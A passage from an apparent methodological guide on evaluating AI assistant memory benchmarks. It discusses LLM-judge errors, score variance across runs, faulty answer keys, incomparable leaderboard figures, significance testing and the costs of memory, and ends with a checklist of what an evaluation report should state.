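| *A-TMA* | Llama 3.3 70B | Answers, acceptable or not | 93.0% | 0.85 |
| *A-TMA* | Llama 3.3 70B | Answers, with a third label for partly correct | 80.0% | 0.70 |
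| Panthi and Abdelfattah | GPT-5.5 | Retrieved memories, relevant or not | 93.9% | 0.87 |

The program that Mishra and Mishra use to trace remembered values into tool calls agreed with a person 93% of the time, the same rate as in *A-TMA*, but its kappa is only 0.63. Solving the kappa formula for the agreement expected by chance gives about 81% for this program, compared with 54% in *A-TMA*.

On LongMemEval, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected 18 correct answers and accepted 16 wrong ones. On LoCoMo, it rejected 293 correct answers and accepted one wrong one. It rejected "3" where the key had "3 weddings", and it failed to match "last week" to the right date. It also rejected correct answers that included a cautious remark such as "no exact date is given". The wrong answers it accepted usually contained the right name with a wrong number or time.

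These mistakes affected some systems more than others. By the corrected labels, the judge rejected about 20% of LightMem's correct LoCoMo answers and about 6% of those from another system, NanoMemory. The correction moved NanoMemory from slightly ahead of a plain search for 20 messages (0.68 to 0.67) to slightly behind it (0.72 to 0.74). Unlike the annotator for *A-TMA*, these annotators could see the judge's verdict, which may have pulled their labels towards it. On LongMemEval, they found no judge errors for either version of the team's own system and 34 for the other eleven methods, so a blind repeat of the labelling would be worthwhile.

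Judges also differ in whether they tend to err by being too strict or too lenient. For *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian-language memory benchmark, a linguist classified the mistakes of two judges. POLLUX was too strict in 64% of its errors, while DeepSeek-R1 was too lenient in 77% of its errors. Scores from the two judges therefore aren't directly comparable.

A random sample may contain few answers of the kind that a judge wrongly accepts. *We audited LoCoMo* (2026), by Penfield Labs, a company that sells a memory system, reports a test of GPT-4o-mini on deliberately wrong answers, using the prompts from published LoCoMo evaluations. The model rejected about 89% of the answers that contained a wrong name or date, but accepted 62.81% of vague answers that identified the right topic and missed every detail. Such a judge might accept "Gary has a preference about the panel at night", which an assistant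 would say if its search had found the right conversation but not the colour. Testers should therefore add some deliberately vague answers to the sample.

Human annotators also make mistakes. *Locomo-Plus* describes a case in which two annotators followed a faulty reference answer and marked a correct reply wrong, while the LLM judge checked the dialogue and marked the reply correct. Annotators should see the dialogue as well as the reference answer.

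### Running and marking the same test again

*Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (Chanhnourack, first published September 2026) measured how much scores on LongMemEval-S vary when the memory stays the same. It tested the search component of Archivist, a memory product from Chanhnourack's own company. The search is ordinary code that returns the same passages every time. Claude Opus 5 read these passages and answered all 500 questions twice, and GPT-4o marked the answers.

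Archivist scored 479 on its first run and 475 on its second. Eight verdicts changed between the runs, six of them from right to wrong. When GPT-4o marked the unchanged answers from the first run again, three verdicts changed and the score fell to 478. A system called Chronos had a published score of 478, so whether Archivist ranks above it depends on which run and which marking one counts.

Marking answers several times on one day may miss some of this variation. At the end of September, GPT-4o marked 144 of the saved answers three times with the same instructions as before, and the three verdicts on each answer matched. But one answer that had passed at the start of the month failed all three times. Testers comparing a new system with an old score should mark the old answers again alongside the new ones.

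Changing the judge reversed the ranking of two readers, the audit's term for models that answer from the retrieved passages. GPT-4o gave 479 points to Opus 5 and 474 to GPT-6.1 Sol, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the same answers 469 and 471. The reversal came entirely from 30 questions about things the user never mentioned, where the assistant should decline to answer. GPT-4o passed 27 of Opus's replies and Sonnet passed 20. A third judge, GLM-5.3, rejected five that GPT-4o had passed. In three of those, Opus corrected the question's false premise and then answered anyway, and the rubric is unclear on whether that counts as declining.

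The choice of reader had a much larger effect. With the same passages, scores ranged from 93 for a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model to 479 for Opus 5, although the top four models were within 14 points of each other. The readers also differed in their tools and background instructions, so the spread isn't due to the models alone. In one run with tools enabled, a web search returned a public discussion that quoted the expected answer, so testers should turn off web access.

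Chanhnourack tuned the system on the same 500 questions, so the scores probably overstate how well it would do on new ones. No person checked the verdicts either. The audit is still useful evidence of instability, because the author published the answers and verdicts, including those from runs that went badly.

### Wrong answers in the key

Several papers and posts say that about 6.4% of LoCoMo's answer key is wrong. The figure comes from Penfield Labs, which lists 99 errors in 1,540 questions. Petrov and colleagues repeat it, citing a comment on LoCoMo's GitHub page. The matching percentages suggest a single audit, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence. Penfield Labs and Petrov's company also sell rival memory products and have an interest in discrediting a benchmark on which others do well.

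Yu and colleagues provide better support. Their annotators found 19 faulty answers among the 314 questions they used (6.1%). These questions come from two of the same ten conversations, so the annotators were rechecking part of the same material.

Typical errors include:

- The key names a "Ferrari 488 GTB", but the conversation mentions only "this beauty" and the image caption describes a red sports car. The model name appears only in a search phrase that memory systems never receive.
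- On a Thursday, a speaker refers to "last Saturday", and the key gives a Sunday.
- Twenty-four questions attribute a statement to the wrong speaker, which penalises systems that track speakers correctly.

Some other questions have no clear answer. Zep, another vendor, cites a question asking when someone went camping, although the person camped in both July and August. Petrov and colleagues object to a question about a man's financial status, for which the key expects "Middle-class or wealthy". The only evidence is a remark that his children have so much while others don't, so the question tests inference more than memory. Zep also explains that most scores leave out the adversarial questions because their reference answers are missing.

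If the audit is right, a perfect system would score about 93.6% on LoCoMo. Three vendors have claimed higher scores, one of 94.7% and two of 96.1%. Their judges may have accepted answers that don't match the key, their systems may have made the same mistakes as the key, or some of the 99 disputed answers may be defensible. In any of these cases, a score above 93.6% would not be a sign of better memory.

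LongMemEval has errors too, though nobody has published a comparable count. One answer in its key gives 15 weeks between two events that are 81 days apart. Chanhnourack found this error by checking only the questions that one reader model got wrong, so the check could not find errors in questions marked correct.

### Why leaderboard scores are not comparable

Mem0's *LoCoMo, LongMemEval & BEAM Leaderboard* (2026) lists LoCoMo scores for Zep of 94.7%, reported by Zep, and 75.1%, measured by ByteRover, a competitor. Mem0 reports 92.5% for its own system, but it scored 66.9% in ByteRover's test, which may have used an older version of Mem0. ByteRover has published both 92.2% and 96.1% for its own system. According to the page, no two of the scores it lists were produced with the same models, judge and search settings.

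The table shows how such differences affected LongMemEval scores, using cases from Chanhnourack.

| What differs | Example |
|---|---|
| Input file | A project called agentmemory V4 claimed a record 481 of 500. Its published code and log name an easier input file, which contains only the sessions with the evidence: about 1.9 per question instead of 40 to 60 |
| Average | Mastra's 94.87% is the mean of its scores on separate question types. Its raw count is 468 of 500, or 93.6% |
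| Judge | OMEGA's 466 of 500 comes from GPT-4.1 instead of the benchmark's usual judge, GPT-4o |
| Reader | Chronos used Claude Opus 4.6, and Archivist used Opus 5 |
| Data version | The benchmark's maintainers released a cleaned file in September 2025, and the Chronos paper doesn't identify which version it used |

Averaging scores by question type gives more weight to each question in the smaller types. LongMemEval has 30 preference questions and 133 multi-session questions, so in an average of its six types, one preference question counts more than four times as much as one multi-session question. A report can use this average or the average over all questions, but it should include the raw counts so that readers can calculate the other.

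An apparent gain can depend on which part of the same reply is scored. On LoCoMo, Chanhnourack measured how many words each answer shared with the answer key. In one run, adding the full Archivist package raised this score by 2.0 points when the whole reply was scored, but the change was −0.04 when only the final answer line was scored. The package may have changed how the model worded its replies without improving the answers.

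### How large a gap has to be

The last section noted that Supermemory finished one point above the recursive summary when Gemini ran both in VehicleMemBench, at 65.8% against 64.8%. If the 500 requests were independent, a score near 65% would have a standard error of

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 500) = 0.021, or 2.1 points

Chen and colleagues wrote ten requests for each of the 50 histories, so the 500 results are not independent. If results within a history have a correlation of 0.1, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.1) = 1.38, to about 2.9 points. The 95% interval around 65% then runs from about 59% to 71%, so a one-point gap could easily be due to chance. The 0.1 is an assumption, and a tester with the results for each request can estimate the real correlation.

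Comparing two systems request by request is more precise than comparing their separate confidence intervals, because hard requests are hard for both. Only the requests that one system passes and the other fails help show which is better. A one-percentage-point gap over 500 requests is a net difference of five requests. Even if the systems differed on only five requests and the same one passed all five, chance would produce a result that one-sided one time in 16 (2 × 0.5⁵) if the systems were equally good. In practice, they probably differ on many more requests, in both directions, which makes the same gap even weaker evidence.

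Supermemory's exact score, 65.79%, matches 327 out of 497 requests but no whole number out of 500. If three requests are missing, the score over all 500 would lie between 65.4% and 66.0%, depending on their outcomes. A few lost requests could change the gap by about half.

A paired bootstrap by history measures the uncertainty without assuming a correlation:

1. For each history, count the requests that each system got right and take the difference.
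2. Draw 50 histories at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Calculate the average difference across the 50.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the averages is the confidence interval.

Resampling whole histories keeps requests that share a store together. Mishra and Mishra resample their series of linked tasks in the same way. The method matters even more for LoCoMo, whose 1,540 questions come from only ten conversations. A correlation of just 0.01 between results from the same conversation would multiply the standard error by about 1.6, and ten conversations are too few for a precise interval.

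Comparing two systems question by question can also show that a gap is unlikely to be due to chance. With GPT-6.1 Sol as the reader, Archivist's full package answered 474 LongMemEval questions correctly, and a simpler search that supplied at most ten sessions answered 454. The full package got 23 questions right that the simpler search missed, while the reverse happened on three. The gain was 4.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 2.2 to 6.0. Chanhnourack couldn't run the same test against Chronos because its published results included only totals.

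Scores for preferences alone are often too uncertain to rank systems. Yu and colleagues' LongMemEval test set has six preference questions, so Mem0's score of 0.83 and their own system's 0.67 differ by one question.

Small regression checks have a similar weakness. Chanhnourack tried a different reader setting on 60 questions that the system already answered correctly, and all 60 answers stayed correct. On the full 500 questions, the new setting scored 15 points lower in one run and 9 points lower in the other. It had broken about 3.4% of the correct answers, and a 60-question check has about a 13% chance (0.966⁶⁰) of missing a change that breaks answers at that rate.

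A bootstrap over histories estimates only how much the score depends on which histories were chosen. To measure how much it would change if the system rebuilt its store or the reader answered again, testers have to repeat those steps. Mishra and Mishra ran nine combinations of domain and difficulty three times each. The gap between the best and worst run averaged 16 points for embedding search, 11 to 12 for a rewritten summary or a fact store, and 7 for the full transcript. A single run of an embedding search is therefore weaker evidence than a single run of a summary. A tester who can do only a few runs should rebuild the store in some of them.

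### What the memory costs

A system pays to build a store once and to read it for every request, so the cost of one request is

cost per request = W / n + R

where W is the cost of writing the store, n is the number of requests that use it, and R is the cost of reading it and answering. In VehicleMemBench, a history has about 93,000 tokens and the summary about 300. Writing the summary means reading the history once, plus the current summary at each of roughly 82 steps, or about 118,000 tokens in total. Spread over ten requests, this comes to about 12,000 tokens each, compared with 93,000 for putting the whole transcript in the prompt every time. With only one request, the summary would cost more than the transcript. The estimate leaves out instructions, generated text, repeated calls within a request and discounts for reused input.

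Many papers report only the memory tokens that reach the answering model, which can leave out most of the processing. In tests by Yu and colleagues, NanoMemory supplied the answering model with an average of 161 tokens per LongMemEval question, but another model first read about 23,800 tokens of retrieved dialogue to produce them. The process took an average of 55 seconds per question, compared with 28 for LightMem. LightMem's time is lower partly because it builds its memory store in advance, and the 28 seconds exclude that work. Waiting time therefore needs to be measured separately from total cost, because users don't wait while the store is being built.

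Mishra and Mishra combine cost and accuracy by dividing the gain in success by the extra cost, both relative to an agent without memory:

success gained per dollar = (success with memory − success without) / (cost with memory − cost without)

The cost figures include every model call that writes or searches the memory. On easy customer-support tasks, an agent cost $0.00046 per task without memory, $0.00066 with a fact store and $0.00126 with the full transcript. Counting only tasks that depend on memory, the fact store gained 4,839 successes per extra dollar, the most of any design. It also gained the most in personal assistance, but embedding search did best in IT operations, with 6,629 successes per extra dollar. The full transcript gained between 1,222 and 1,741 across the three domains.

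Leaving out the cost of writing to memory would have changed these numbers greatly. The earlier fact store, which used hand-written patterns, cost nothing to write to and gained about 17,300 successes per dollar in customer support. That figure excludes the effort of writing and tuning the patterns.

The inverse of the ratio is the break-even value, the amount a successful task must be worth for the memory to pay for itself. For the customer-support fact store, it is about $0.0002. A wrong action will usually cost far more than memory this cheap, so a tester should first compare how often each design fails, then use cost to choose among those that are reliable enough. These prices date from mid-2026 and will change, so a report should also give token counts.

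### What a report should state

Penfield Labs asks for the ingestion method, the embedding model, the answer and judge prompts, the judge model, the number of runs and their standard deviation. A report on stored preferences needs more than that:

- the data file and its version, the questions left out, and any questions used to tune the system
- the version of the memory product, the models that wrote the store and answered, and the tools they could use
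- who makes the tested product and who ran the test
- raw counts for the whole test and for each type of preference
- results for the no-memory, gold-memory and plain-transcript runs
- the judge's agreement with people on a sample from this test, with the numbers of correct answers rejected and wrong answers accepted
- how many times the store was built, the requests run and the answers marked, with every result
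- a confidence interval that treats each history as a unit
- tokens, money and waiting time, separately for writing and reading
- the result for every request, so that others can run paired comparisons
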